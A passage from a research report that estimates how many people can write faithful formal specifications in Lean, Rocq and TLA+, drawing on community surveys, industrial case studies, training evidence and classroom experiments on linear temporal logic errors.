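Rothgang then pointed out that the forum had 12,000 members, and that many Lean users were not on it. Someone else said the VS Code extension had been downloaded almost 90,000 times. Another 40,000 installs had come through Open VSX, a separate store for other editors. Shreyas Srinivas warned against reading these figures as numbers of people. They include everyone who installed Lean for a workshop and never opened it again, and they count a person with several computers several times. He had installed the extension on two or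 three dozen virtual machines, which are simulated computers created and discarded as needed. The VS Code figure also misses anyone who uses another editor. He said that even if only 20 per cent of the downloads came from active users, that would still be impressive.

One member suggested counting users centrally, as a single total with no personal details. Others objected to any tracking, or said that a decent system would let people opt out and so would undercount, and the member withdrew the idea. Someone proposed a survey instead, but was told that it would add little because the people likely to answer were already active on the forum.

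The thread gave only a range for the number of Lean users. If Srinivas's 20 per cent were right for both stores, Lean would have about 26,000 active users, or more than 30 for every Mathlib contributor. But the 20 per cent was only an illustration, and some active users may be first-year students three weeks into a course.

### The Rocq survey

In February 2022, a working group of developers and researchers surveyed users of Rocq, then called Coq, with 109 questions. *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users* (de Almeida Borges, Casanueva Artís et al., 2023) describes the process. The group met weekly for a year and a half to design, advertise and analyse the survey. They tested a draft on a few volunteers, who took about half an hour over the multiple-choice part, and then published it in English and Chinese. They advertised it on Coq's forums, chat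 channel, mailing list and website, and in the communities of related languages.

A survey of users of Coq, now called Rocq, received 466 responses. This made it the largest survey of any proof assistant's users, and the later journal version, *Lessons for interactive theorem proving researchers from a survey*, still describes it that way. People who had never used Coq could take part, and some respondents had stopped using it. Of the respondents, 390 had used it in the previous year.

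About 64 per cent of respondents had used Coq for more than two years, and about 40 per cent for more than five. Forty-six per cent had a doctorate, compared with 3 per cent in a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow that year. Fifty-four per cent worked for universities or other academic employers, and 32 per cent were students. The working group had expected researchers and students to dominate, but its summary for users, *Coq Community Survey 2022 Results*, also calls the private sector's share "quite significant". About 17 per cent were learners, who had used Coq only to learn it or to learn something else through it.

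About 67 per cent used Coq to verify software. This helps estimate N because Mathlib's history contains mainly people who formalize mathematics, and a restricted system would also need people who can specify programs. If the same shares hold among the 390 recent users, about 260 had used Coq for software verification and about 155 had more than five years' experience. Nobody asked them whether they could write a faithful specification, so five years of use is only a proxy for that ability.

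De Almeida Borges and colleagues note that their respondents were not a random sample, and that only people with enough time and motivation would have finished such a long questionnaire. The team asked teachers to pass the survey on to students but doesn't know how many did, and it failed to find volunteers for Japanese and Russian translations. Beginners are therefore probably under-represented, but this matters little here because few beginners can write specifications. Missing busy engineers who use Coq every day but ignore surveys matters more.

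### TLA+

Of the three languages, TLA+ has the fewest public records of its users, because they mostly write specifications for their own employers and have no equivalent of Mathlib to record contributors' names. About 20 people attended the 2025 TLA+ community event, half from universities and half from industry. The event was held alongside an academic conference in North America, so attendance depended as much on who could travel there as on who uses the language.

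The TLA+ (2022) community survey is more useful for its questions than for a headcount. Respondents rated their own expertise on a five-step scale from "I can neither read nor write TLA+" to "I am an expert". The three steps in between were for people who could write simple specifications, people who were productive in the language, and people who could write useful specifications for work but struggled to do so. No other survey discussed here had such direct questions about the skill that N is meant to count.

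The scale still has weaknesses. The code that analyses the answers ranks people who struggle to write useful specifications below people who can write simple ones. The order should arguably be reversed for estimating N, since someone who struggles but eventually writes a useful specification can still give a restricted system work. The scale also has no step for people who can read TLA+ but not write it. Finally, people rated themselves, and an engineer who doesn't notice that a specification omits a condition may still feel productive.

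A count of TLA+ users is in one respect a better guide to how many people can write specifications than a count of Lean or Rocq users. Most engineers who use TLA+ leave the checking to the model checker TLC, so a regular user spends most of the time on specification, whereas a regular Lean user may spend most of it on proof.

### Why responses are not users

Surveys show that these communities are small compared with those of ordinary programming languages. The Rust Survey Team's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026) reports 7,156 completed responses for Rust, a language for fast and reliable software. Kulesza's *Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey* (2026) reports 5,379 for Go, which many companies use for internet services. The Coq survey's 466 responses are about a fifteenth of the Rust total and a twelfth of the Go total.

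The programming language Haskell is a fairer comparison, because it has a strong academic following and many of the Coq respondents had used it. *State of Haskell 2025 results* reports 1,413 responses, 1,021 of them from current users, and about 1,000 responses in 2022. Coq's 2022 survey drew nearly half as many.

The survey responses don't show that Coq had half as many users, because the number of responses also depends on how many users hear about a survey and how many of those finish it. Both can change a lot from one survey to the next. OCSF, the foundation that supports the OCaml language, said that its 2022 survey attracted far fewer respondents than the one before. De Almeida Borges and colleagues take this as a warning that people tire of repeated surveys, and suggest that proof assistant communities may need to wait three years or more between them. The Rust team saw a slight fall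 in responses in 2025 and thought that its own shorter surveys during the year might have contributed. It also warned against extrapolating too far from "a mere 7 000 answers".

Small communities may be easier to reach. A Coq user who reads the mailing list probably saw the announcement several times and may have known someone in the working group, while a Go programmer in a bank may never look at the Go team's website. If so, the gap between Coq and Go in users is wider than the gap in responses. But the Coq response rate itself matters more than whether it was higher than Go's. There were 780 recent Coq users if half of them answered and 7,800 if one in twenty did, and nothing in the survey rules out either number.

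### A guess about proof writers

The only direct estimate of the number of experts comes from Kleppmann, who wrote in December 2025 that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write proofs on the scale of the one for the seL4 operating system kernel. He called this a "wild guess" and gave no calculation. He thought such proofs required PhD-level training and a lot of arcane knowledge about the proof assistant being used.

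His guess looks reasonable given the survey. About 155 recent Coq users with more than five years' experience answered it. Many of them would have verified software, though probably few had attempted anything as large as seL4. The seL4 proof is in Isabelle, another proof assistant with its own experts.

Kleppmann's guess is about people who can write proofs, but a formal-only interface would need people who can write specifications. If he is right that specifications are far easier to write than proofs, N should be larger than a few hundred, since nearly everyone who can produce a large proof must also be able to state what it proves, and other people can write the statement but not the proof. How much larger depends on how many people have learned to write specifications but haven't mastered proof. TLA+ users are the obvious group, but nobody has counted them.

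### Three estimates of N

The estimates below count people who could, without help, use Lean, Rocq or TLA+ to write a faithful specification of a moderately complicated problem in their own field. They are based on the figures above and a series of assumptions, and each step is open to dispute. Each estimate uses only one type of figure per language, such as Mathlib contributors, forum members or installs, to avoid counting the same person more than once.

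The low estimate includes only people with some visible record. For Lean, it is about 190, if a quarter of Mathlib's 770 contributors are still active and have written their own definitions and statements. For Rocq, it is 250, assuming that the survey reached everyone and counting only the 64 per cent of its 390 recent users who had more than two years' experience. For TLA+, it is 100, if there are five capable people for each of the 20 who attended the 2025 event.

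The middle estimate includes people who leave less of a record. For Lean, it counts one in ten of the forum's 12,000 members, or 1,200 people. For Rocq, it assumes that one in five recent users answered the survey, which implies 1,950 users, and that half of them could write a faithful specification, which gives about 1,000. The half is lower than the 64 per cent in the low estimate because people who didn't answer the survey were probably less experienced. There is no figure to build on for TLA+, so the middle estimate assumes as many capable people as for Rocq.

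The high estimate for Lean is 13,000 people, if 20 per cent of the 130,000 installs from August 2025 belong to active users and half of those users can write specifications. For Rocq it is about 5,000, if only one in twenty recent users answered the survey and 64 per cent of all recent users can write specifications. The estimate for TLA+ is again the same as for Rocq.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
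| Lean | 190 | 1,200 | 13,000 |
| Rocq | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| TLA+ | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 540 | 3,200 | 23,000 |
| Reduction for people in two rows | 25% | 15% | none |
| Estimate of N | about 400 | about 2,700 | about 23,000 |

Some people write more than one of these languages, so the total counts them more than once. The Coq survey asked about other proof assistants and found that Agda, which is not in the table, was the most common among respondents. The organisers had advertised in the Agda and Lean communities, so the survey probably overstates how many Coq users know those two languages. Other evidence suggests the overlap is modest. Lean has done best among mathematicians, most researchers who use Coq are computer scientists, and TLA+ appeals to engineers who may never use a proof assistant. The 15 per cent reduction is a guess consistent with this evidence.

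An error in that guess would not matter much. Even if every capable Rocq and TLA+ user also wrote Lean, the middle estimate would still be at least 1,200 people, the figure in the Lean row. Double counting can therefore inflate the middle total by a factor of at most 2.7, while the high estimate is more than 50 times the low one. Nearly all of that range comes from not knowing how many users there are and what share of them can write a faithful specification.

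The TLA+ row is the least reliable. If 10,000 engineers can write useful TLA+, which the evidence above doesn't rule out, the middle estimate would be about four times as large. The low estimate is no bigger than Kleppmann's guess at how many people can write large proofs, which is a much harder skill, so it looks too low. The high estimate seems too high, mainly because it assumes that half of active Lean users can already write faithful specifications, when many of them are students.

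The table also leaves out people who know only other languages. According to Baanen and colleagues, the main archive of Isabelle proofs had 4.8 million lines in 2025, compared with 1.9 million for Mathlib. Isabelle experts would add to N if the interface accepted their language. If it accepted only Lean, they and everyone in the Rocq and TLA+ rows would have to learn Lean first, and the middle estimate would start at 1,200.

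An expert has to understand the user's field as well as Lean, Rocq or TLA+, so the number available for any particular problem may be a few dozen.

If each expert poses 20 faithful problems a year, as in the earlier example, the three estimates imply totals of about 8,000, 54,000 and 460,000 problems a year. Even at the highest rate, a solver that could attempt 40 million a year would be almost 99 per cent idle unless people reused their specifications. If N grew as fast as Mathlib's list of contributors, about 26 per cent a year, it would take around nine years to get from the middle estimate to the high one.

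## Industry staffing, hiring and training

If employers trained their own staff to write specifications, the number of specification writers could grow faster than Mathlib's list of contributors. How much this would help depends on how long the training takes and whether employers would have enough specification work for the people they train.

### Who writes specifications at work

Companies publish little about how they hire and train people to write formal specifications, or how many they employ. Lamport explains in *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* that companies rarely discuss how they engineer their products and that their specifications are almost always proprietary. His page collects accounts from engineers at Intel, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, who describe products and bugs but give no team sizes.

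Oracle's cloud division comes closest to reporting how many of its engineers can write formal specifications. Its engineers began using TLA+ in 2015, and by 2024 they had written hundreds of specifications for dozens of services. If "hundreds" means 300 and each took a month, three people working full time could have written nearly all of them. The same total could have come from 100 engineers who each wrote three, so it is weak evidence of how many people at Oracle can write TLA+.

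At Intel, a separate verification team used TLA+ to model a new protocol for keeping a processor's memory caches consistent. The team filed 45 issues before the detailed hardware design began, and a design lead credited it with finding hundreds of bugs. In the areas the team covered, one bug in the processor's internal design still reached the finished chip. According to Intel's account, this happened because the team had accepted an unfounded claim that the logic in question would never interact with certain protocols. The model checker could not have caught this mistake, because it was in the information people had supplied about the chip.

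At Microsoft, the engineers who build a product often write its specifications. The team behind Cosmos DB, a database spread across many data centres, specified its core algorithms and the five levels of consistency it offers customers, which determine how up to date the data they read will be. Cheng Huang, an engineering manager in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, says his group does not require applicants to know TLA+ but weighs such knowledge significantly, as a sign that they care about quality. His group wrote one specification mainly for practice. To their surprise, the model checker found a fault in the design, even though they had carefully reviewed the code and stress-tested it for many days.

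An employer using a formal-only interface could have either a specialist team or its product engineers write the specifications. Specialists already know how to write them but have to learn from others what the product should do. Product engineers know more about that but need training in the formal language. If that training is quick, the employer can draw on its whole engineering staff, and the present number of specialists matters much less.

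### How long it takes to learn

Some programmers say they learned TLA+ quickly. Lamport quotes one, known only as Rico, who expected to struggle for a couple of days but modelled his algorithm, found the problem and checked the solution in half a day. At Dropbox, an engineer new to TLA+ specified a protocol for committing a transaction across several machines, with guidance from a colleague, Bogdan Munteanu. According to Munteanu, the engineer needed longer to understand the protocol than to learn TLA+. The engineer then helped another Dropbox engineer specify his own protocol, and they found a bug in it.

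These stories are weak evidence about training in general. They come from volunteers, and people who gave up had little reason to write to Lamport. Munteanu also already knew that the first Dropbox protocol would fail in certain situations, and so could check the model against a known answer. Rico and both Dropbox engineers used PlusCal, a notation that resembles an ordinary programming language and is automatically translated into TLA+. Rico found TLA+ itself "cumbersome". Helwer (2025), in *The current state of TLA⁺ development*, likes its syntax but says others struggle with it.

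*A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA⁺ Practice* (Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer, 2024) found 290 papers from 2013 to 2023. Sixteen remained after it excluded duplicates, papers that did not cover industrial use, and papers with too little information on the review's questions. Ten of the 16 were about cloud computing, and engineers had mostly used TLA⁺ early in the design of a system.

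The review identifies two main difficulties. One is a steep learning curve, for which it cites two of the papers without saying how long the engineers took to learn TLA+. The other is deciding how much detail to include. A very detailed model takes a lot of work to write and may have too many states for the model checker to search, while a very simple one may leave out whatever causes the bug. Bögli and colleagues warn that the papers probably make TLA+ look better than it is, since companies seldom publish accounts of failure. Engineers at companies that succeeded with TLA+ had little reason to exaggerate how hard it was to learn, so their complaints deserve some weight.

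Proof assistants seem to take much longer to learn. Kleppmann's guess that proofs as large as seL4's require PhD-level training is an extreme case, but most of the extra learning time comes from the proofs. When the TLA+ model checker finds a violation, it shows the sequence of steps that led to it, which a beginner can follow. The checker can do this because it searches a finite number of states, so engineers often check a small version of their system, with perhaps three machines instead of any number. A proof can cover every case, but someone has to find the proof. When an attempt fails, the user may not know whether the statement is false or the proof needs another idea.

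Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, falls between the two. Next to each piece of code, the programmer writes what the code may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its result. Dafny then tries to prove the guarantee automatically, and the programmer adds hints where it fails. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou et al., 2025) reports interviews of about an hour each with 14 Dafny users. All had worked on a project of more than 500 lines, and 11 had at least a master's degree.

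In a study by Mugnier and colleagues, participants with a background in formal methods thought Dafny was simple, and one had learned it "on the fly". Those from software engineering complained of a steep learning curve and sometimes doubted that the effort was worthwhile. This contrast relies on brief remarks by a few people. The researchers recruited participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and earlier participants, so they probably missed people who had tried Dafny and given up.

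Much of the participants' frustration was with proofs. In one example, Dafny could not prove that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, and its error message did not explain what was missing. Several participants had seen finished proofs stop working after a small change to the code or a new version of Dafny. One spent a month on major restructuring to deal with the problem.

A restricted system would take over this work, so training its users might take about as long as training TLA+ users, even if they wrote in Lean. Users would still find it difficult to decide how much detail to include, because a better solver can handle a larger model but cannot determine which details matter to them.

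How long the scarcity would last depends heavily on training time. If every capable person trained one colleague a year to the same standard, the number of specification writers would double each year and grow from the middle estimate of 2,700 to the high estimate of 23,000 in just over three years. If training each colleague took three years, the same growth would take about nine years. The number would then double every three years, which is about as fast as Mathlib's list of contributors has been growing.

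Teaching would also leave experts less time to write specifications. If they spent 100 of their 500 hours a year teaching, they would write 20 per cent fewer in the first year. In the second year, with twice as many writers, total output would be 60 per cent higher than before the teaching began.

### What professionals say is missing

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked leading specialists what was stopping industry from using formal methods more widely. Of the 170 people invited, 130 replied, including three Turing Award winners. Each could choose up to 12 obstacles from a list. The most common choice, at 71.5 per cent, was that engineers lack proper training. About 64 per cent chose the steep learning curve, and 62 per cent chose developers' reluctance to change how they work.

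Half the respondents thought universities paid too little attention to formal methods, and another 31.5 per cent thought the attention was sufficient but scattered. About four in five said the subject belonged in bachelor's courses and about as many said master's courses, while fewer than a third chose doctoral studies. If universities followed this advice, many more engineers would learn the basics before starting work, though they would probably not learn enough to write specifications unaided.

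Garavel and colleagues chose their respondents for their contributions to formal methods. Such people may tend to think that industry would use the methods if only engineers understood them. The survey's list of 17 obstacles also left out the possibility that companies do not know what they want to specify, so anyone who believed this had to write it in under "other". Some respondents raised it elsewhere in the survey. When asked whether industry was ready for extensive use of formal methods, 19 commented that this was true only in certain fields, and one comment described these as fields "where requirements are well understood".

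Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed a broader group. They advertised a questionnaire through professional networks and mailing lists between August 2017 and March 2019 and received 216 responses, which they estimate came from only 1 to 2 per cent of the people they reached. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants, and 72 per cent had used them in academic work. Some had done both.

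Respondents rated seven obstacles as tough, moderate or not an issue. Scalability, meaning whether formal methods can cope with large and varied systems, ranked toughest, followed by skills and education. Respondents who had never used formal methods in engineering practice worried more about skills than the others did. Gleirscher and Marmsoler suggest this may be because many of these respondents were students. Practitioners worried more about scalability.

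A very capable solver should make scalability less of a problem, at least where the difficulty is finding proofs. Skills might then become the main obstacle. But the survey can't show that writing specifications is the skill in short supply, because its skills category also covers awareness of the methods and the availability of experienced users. A shortage of people who can write proofs would have produced the same answers, and that shortage would hardly matter with a restricted system.

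Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, interviewed seven engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial language for building and verifying software embedded in machines and devices. Verum, Dezyne's maker, chose the candidates, and one of the paper's authors works there, so the interviewees were probably more favourable than average. Even so, all seven said that Dezyne was difficult to use, and especially to learn. The paper describes the learning curve as fairly flat for experienced programmers, which suggests that Dezyne's designers and users disagree about how hard it is to learn.

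One of the seven said that Dezyne had reduced surprises in low-level code, and that the main problem was now "Am I modelling the right thing?" This engineer already knew Dezyne, so more training in it would not have answered that question.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

Wayne argues in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that the difficulty is more fundamental than a lack of training. Outsiders who doubt that a specification is right usually worry that the customer will turn out to want a different product. Wayne thinks this is a reason to delay verification until the customer has decided, and that some requirements, such as not crashing, are clear from the start.

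Wayne thinks a more fundamental problem is that "we often don't know what we want the spec to be", because people think about requirements in human terms. His example is a program that must distinguish parks from birds. A person could explain the difference with pictures, but turning those examples into a formal definition of a bird is very hard. Hiring more people who know Lean would not supply the definition. But he says that experts find suitable specifications all the time.

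Mugnier and colleagues report that when nobody had fully stated the requirements, participants in the Dafny interviews wrote specifications by combining information from documentation, tests and existing code. The documentation was often vague or incomplete. Tests were more precise, but each covered only particular inputs, and one participant described having to generalise them into theorems. Code contained details that appeared nowhere else, such as which error to return for an invalid input, but another participant found it "extremely time-consuming" to study Java code and work out its abstract properties.

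This participant's account suggests that Drexler's proposal to use old software as a specification would take more work than it seems to. Unless the new program is meant to copy the old one exactly, someone has to do the slow reading that the participant described.

Two participants who verify cryptographic software work in a more orderly way. They first write the requirements in English, without mentioning code, and use words such as "MUST" and "MAY" in a fixed sense. A tool called Duvet copies each requirement into the program next to the relevant code, and a developer then translates it into Dafny. One of the two said this had been highly effective, but Mugnier and colleagues note that the extra layer of translation takes a lot of work to design and maintain.

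A similar method could work with a formal-only interface. People who know the product would write the specification in English, and a smaller number of specialists would translate it into a formal language. The specialists would spend less time finding out what to specify, but someone who can read the formal version would still have to check that it matches the English.

Even experienced people miss requirements. One participant with at least ten years' experience described running a verified program alongside the one it would replace and comparing their outputs. His team had already tested the new program extensively with automatically generated inputs, but the team found another seven or eight differences over months of comparison. When a new program has to behave like the old one, each difference means the team must change the specification as well as the code.

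Some errors do come from inexperience. Another participant described a function that calculates a discount from a number and a percentage. Its specification required the percentage to be between 0 and 100 but guaranteed only that the result would not be negative, so a function that always returned zero would have satisfied it. Mugnier and colleagues give a stronger version, which also requires that the result normally be no larger than the original number, but zero satisfies that too. A full specification would state that the result equals the number multiplied by the percentage and divided by 100. Everybody involved presumably knew how to calculate a percentage, so the missing skill was writing specifications.

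Code review is one of the few chances to catch such a mistake. Ten of the 14 participants used it, and they concentrated on specifications because Dafny had already checked the proofs. However, reviewers from a software engineering background tended to concentrate on the executable code. People trained in formal methods therefore read the specification most closely, which suggests that skilled readers of specifications can be scarce as well as skilled writers.

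### What more training would change

Training ten times as many specialists should increase the number of specifications about tenfold if skilled people are the scarce resource. If requirements are scarce instead, the new specialists would spend much of their time waiting for answers from the people who know what the software is for. The formula for the posing rate does not include this delay because it uses only the specialists' hours.

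In the earlier invented example, each specification took 20 hours, 12 of them spent in conversations about what people wanted. Suppose the people who can answer such questions have 900,000 hours a year to spare between them. Two thousand specialists working 500 hours a year each would write 50,000 specifications, and the conversations would take 600,000 of those spare hours. With 20,000 specialists, output would stop at 75,000 specifications a year, because the conversations would use all 900,000 hours.

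Employers may not want many more specifications than they already get. If they would pay for only 50,000 a year, training more specialists would not increase the number written.

| What is scarce | Specifications a year with 2,000 specialists | With 20,000 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Time of people who know the requirements | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Demand from employers | 50,000 | 50,000 |

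Some evidence suggests that demand for specification experts has been weak. Wayne thinks that proving all of a program's code correct is a waste of money for most of the industry, because cheaper methods can remove nearly all the errors. In 2020, Garavel and colleagues wrote that employers were giving many engineers with expertise in formal methods other priorities, especially in AI. Employers who badly needed people to write specifications would probably not have done this. Demand may have risen since then, as companies such as Axiom Math have begun recruiting people who know Lean.

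Experience in chip design suggests that strong demand can create a workforce. Hardware companies have used formal methods for decades, and some experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues saw virtually no gap between research and industry in that field. Demand can also spread from one company to another. Six Amazon engineers published an article in 2015 about their use of TLA+, and Bögli and colleagues found that seven of the 16 papers they reviewed cited it. A team at Huawei named the article as a key reason for trying TLA+.

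Past demand, however, is a poor guide to what would happen with a restricted system. A specification is worth less to an employer if proving that the software meets it takes years of expert work. If a solver could supply the proofs with little expert work, many more specifications would be worth paying for, and employers would have a reason to train more people. The time needed to find out what to specify would then matter more.

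Who is trained would matter as well as how many. An engineer who learns to specify a system she already understands does not have to explain it to a specialist, so she can relieve both shortages. Lamport gives several examples. The Cosmos DB team found a critical bug while writing a specification, before it had written any code. Jason Gustafson, an engineer working on Kafka, which passes data between programs, used TLA+ to find four cases in which Kafka's protocol for copying data could have lost some. Engineers had been revising that protocol for several years, and Gustafson's first attempt at a fix contained another bug, which the model checker found.

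These examples also show that writing a specification can help people discover what they want. Three-quarters of the experts in Garavel and colleagues' survey chose capturing and formalising requirements as one of the most useful applications of formal methods. More training could therefore partly ease a shortage of requirements, especially if the trainees already work on the product. It would help less with Wayne's examples of parks and birds, because even the people who know the subject best may be unable to define what they recognise.

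## Experiments on how well people write and read specifications

The estimates of N rest on guesses about how many users of Lean, Rocq and TLA+ can write a faithful specification. Researchers have tested this skill more directly by describing a property in English, asking people to express it formally, and comparing the answers with a formula known to be correct. Krishnamurthi and Nelson, in *The Human in Formal Methods*, point out that teachers have such an answer key, whereas people in industry rarely write a specification that already exists. The error rates below therefore come from classrooms and questionnaires.

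### A light that comes on exactly once

Most of these experiments use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for describing how a system behaves over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is an endless sequence of states. `always(p)` means p holds now and in every later state, and `eventually(p)` means p holds now or in some later state. `next_state(p)` means p holds in the next state. `p until q` means q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before then.

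Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a vehicle whose headlight must come on, at once or later, whenever its engine is on:

```
always(engine implies eventually(headlight))
```

Without `always`, the formula covers only the first state. A vehicle whose engine is off at the start would satisfy it, even if the engine later ran for ever with the headlight off. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which a missing `always` was the most common error in writing LTL. Every writing question had at least one answer with this mistake.

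Another error caught several experienced researchers. The question asked for a formula saying that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A typical wrong answer was:

```
eventually(red and next_state(always(not red)))
```

This seems to say that the light comes on at some point and is off from then on. But consider a light that comes on twice:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
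|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | on | off |

The formula requires some state in which the light is on and after which it stays off. State 3 qualifies, so the formula is true, even though the light was also on in state 1. What the formula really says is that the light comes on at least once and eventually goes off for good. A correct version also rules out earlier flashes:

```
(not red) until (red and next_state(always(not red)))
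```

In the example, the part after `until` is true only in state 3, so the light would have to be off in states 1 and 2. The light is on in state 1, so the formula is false, as it should be.

People who make this mistake seem to read `eventually` as "the first time that". Four of the researchers' answers contained the error, and 12 of 57 students made it too. If "red" meant "the program charges the customer's card", a program that charged the card 50 times and then stopped would satisfy the faulty formula. A restricted system asked for a program that charges the card once could return the one that charges it 50 times, with a valid proof that it satisfies the formula.

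### How often people get it wrong

In 2021, Greenman and Krishnamurthi's group tested 57 students after four lectures on LTL, a lab session and two assignments. Each student translated five English sentences into LTL and five formulas into English, and judged whether nine traces satisfied given formulas. The students got full credit for an honest attempt, right or wrong. Later that year, 29 researchers, most of them working in formal methods, answered a random selection of the same questions. In 2022, 11 more students answered similar questions while explaining their reasoning aloud.

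Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Some groups answered questions about LTL and a variant in which traces end.

| Group | People | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when describing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students after an LTL course unit, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
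| Researchers who had met LTL before | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students on a course about autonomous agents, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| The same course, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Attendees of a specialist symposium and their colleagues | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| Engineering students with no lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| The same course after a lecture, with harder questions | 24 | 63% | 39% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the questions and conditions differed. The symposium group had 15 minutes for the test, although more than half finished it later, and only 11 said they knew the finite variant well. The researchers wrote two formulas each, or 58 in all. With so few answers, their true error rate could plausibly be from about 17 to 40 per cent.

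Some of the errors came from ambiguity in the English. Asked to specify that a blue light "will turn on", some students required it to be off first, though the intended meaning allowed it to be on already. Eighteen of the answers from the 57 students were correct for a reasonable but unintended reading, which accounts for about six points of their 47 per cent. It seems harsh to call these errors of logic, but they would still matter if a specialist were translating someone else's request, because the formula would not match what that person meant.

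Other errors came from the design of the language. The 57 students wrote their formulas in Electrum, which adds LTL to Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. At the time, Electrum used `after` to mean "in the next state", as in `after(red)`. Some students wrote it between two clauses, as in English (`red after not red`). Electrum treated the spaces around the word as "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. When Greenman and colleagues reported the problem, Alloy's board agreed that only line breaks should mean "and", so that the mistake produces an error message. Changes like this can raise the share of faithful specifications without training anybody.

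A much more encouraging result comes from the 2023 students of autonomous agents, who did the earlier LTL test as homework before they took the test in the table. They got 92 per cent of their homework answers right, counting all three types of question, so Greenman and colleagues analysed only their later answers about finite traces. The students may have been better prepared, or may have used software to check their homework. Either way, students who have had some teaching do not always get about half their answers wrong.

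The online tutor provides a larger but less controlled set of answers. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of its multiple-choice questions, getting 23 per cent wrong, according to Prasad and colleagues. The tutor builds the wrong options from known misconceptions and gives learners more practice on their weak points, so the error rate depends partly on how hard it makes the questions.

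### Reading is easier, but readers miss faults

Every group in the table made fewer mistakes when describing formulas than when writing them. This supports counting readers and writers of specifications separately, since there are probably more competent readers. But describing a formula is easier than noticing that it doesn't match what somebody wanted.

For example, the formula in one reading question required the red light, each time it was on, to go off in the next state and come back on in the one after. Several people described this as a light that blinks for ever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, because the requirement applies only when the light is on. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have avoided the mistake if the question had also asked for an example that satisfied the formula and one that did not.

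In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a task closer to checking a specification. They showed 62 people the starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag, along with a specification for the blue team's plans. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can set time limits and numerical thresholds. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants judged 30 cases each, deciding whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

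On average, participants got 45 per cent right. Since half the specifications were valid, a person who approved every one without reading it would have averaged 50 per cent. Participants did well on valid specifications but caught fewer than half of those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who read the faulty sorting specification and pictured an ordinary sorting program would make the same mistake.

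Each participant saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. People preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols cannot explain most of the errors. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If the same is true at work, asking experts how sure they are would be a poor way to find specifications that need another look.

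These participants had never done the task before, and most were volunteers from the general public. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the top scorer. An engineer would know the system and may face an accident investigation after approving a bad specification. The 45 per cent figure should therefore not be used as an estimate of professional reviewers' accuracy, but the tendency to approve bad specifications probably generalises better to professionals. Siu and colleagues found signs of this tendency when they reanalysed the 2021 and 2022 LTL answers, and note that earlier research on Z, an older specification language, had found it too.

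They also looked at 25 papers claiming that people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) studied a different fault, inconsistent specifications, at the engineering company Bosch. Engineers there divide a system into components, divide those into smaller ones, and give each a contract that states what it may assume and what it must guarantee. The specifications are inconsistent if the contracts of the smaller components don't together guarantee what the larger component must.

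In a survey, 41 Bosch automotive engineers reported that formal notation was hard to understand and inconsistencies were hard to find. In an experiment, another 13 compared a model checker's raw output with an explanation that highlighted the faulty components and requirements. Most said the explanation helped them understand better and faster. These are opinions, and the experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. A model checker can find an inconsistency by itself because it compares one formal statement with another, but it cannot detect a consistent contract that specifies the wrong behavior. Better explanations would therefore help engineers repair specifications, but not judge whether the specifications match what was intended.

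People seem to do better when they judge examples. In the follow-up tests by Greenman and colleagues, the students of autonomous agents made errors on only 2 to 3 per cent of questions about whether a trace satisfied a formula, and the symposium group on 8 per cent. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that uses examples to help a person choose between several candidate formulas. The tool finds a trace that one candidate allows and another forbids, and the person judges whether the trace is acceptable. This repeats until one candidate or none is left. In experiments, PICK worked significantly better than showing people the formulas.

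*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL notation needed medians of 8, 10 and 13 judgements to choose between three, seven and nine candidates. For a formal-only interface, this would mean that a nurse could help check a specification she could not read. But the tool can only compare the candidates it has, and if they all allow the same bad behaviour, it will never show her an example of it. It also needs a language in which software can always find a trace that separates two formulas. Lean is too expressive for that, since no procedure can decide in general whether two Lean statements are equivalent.

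None of these experiments shows how long it takes to notice a mismatch. Siu and colleagues report no times, and Greenman and colleagues timed only their questionnaire as a whole.

### Experts and longer specifications

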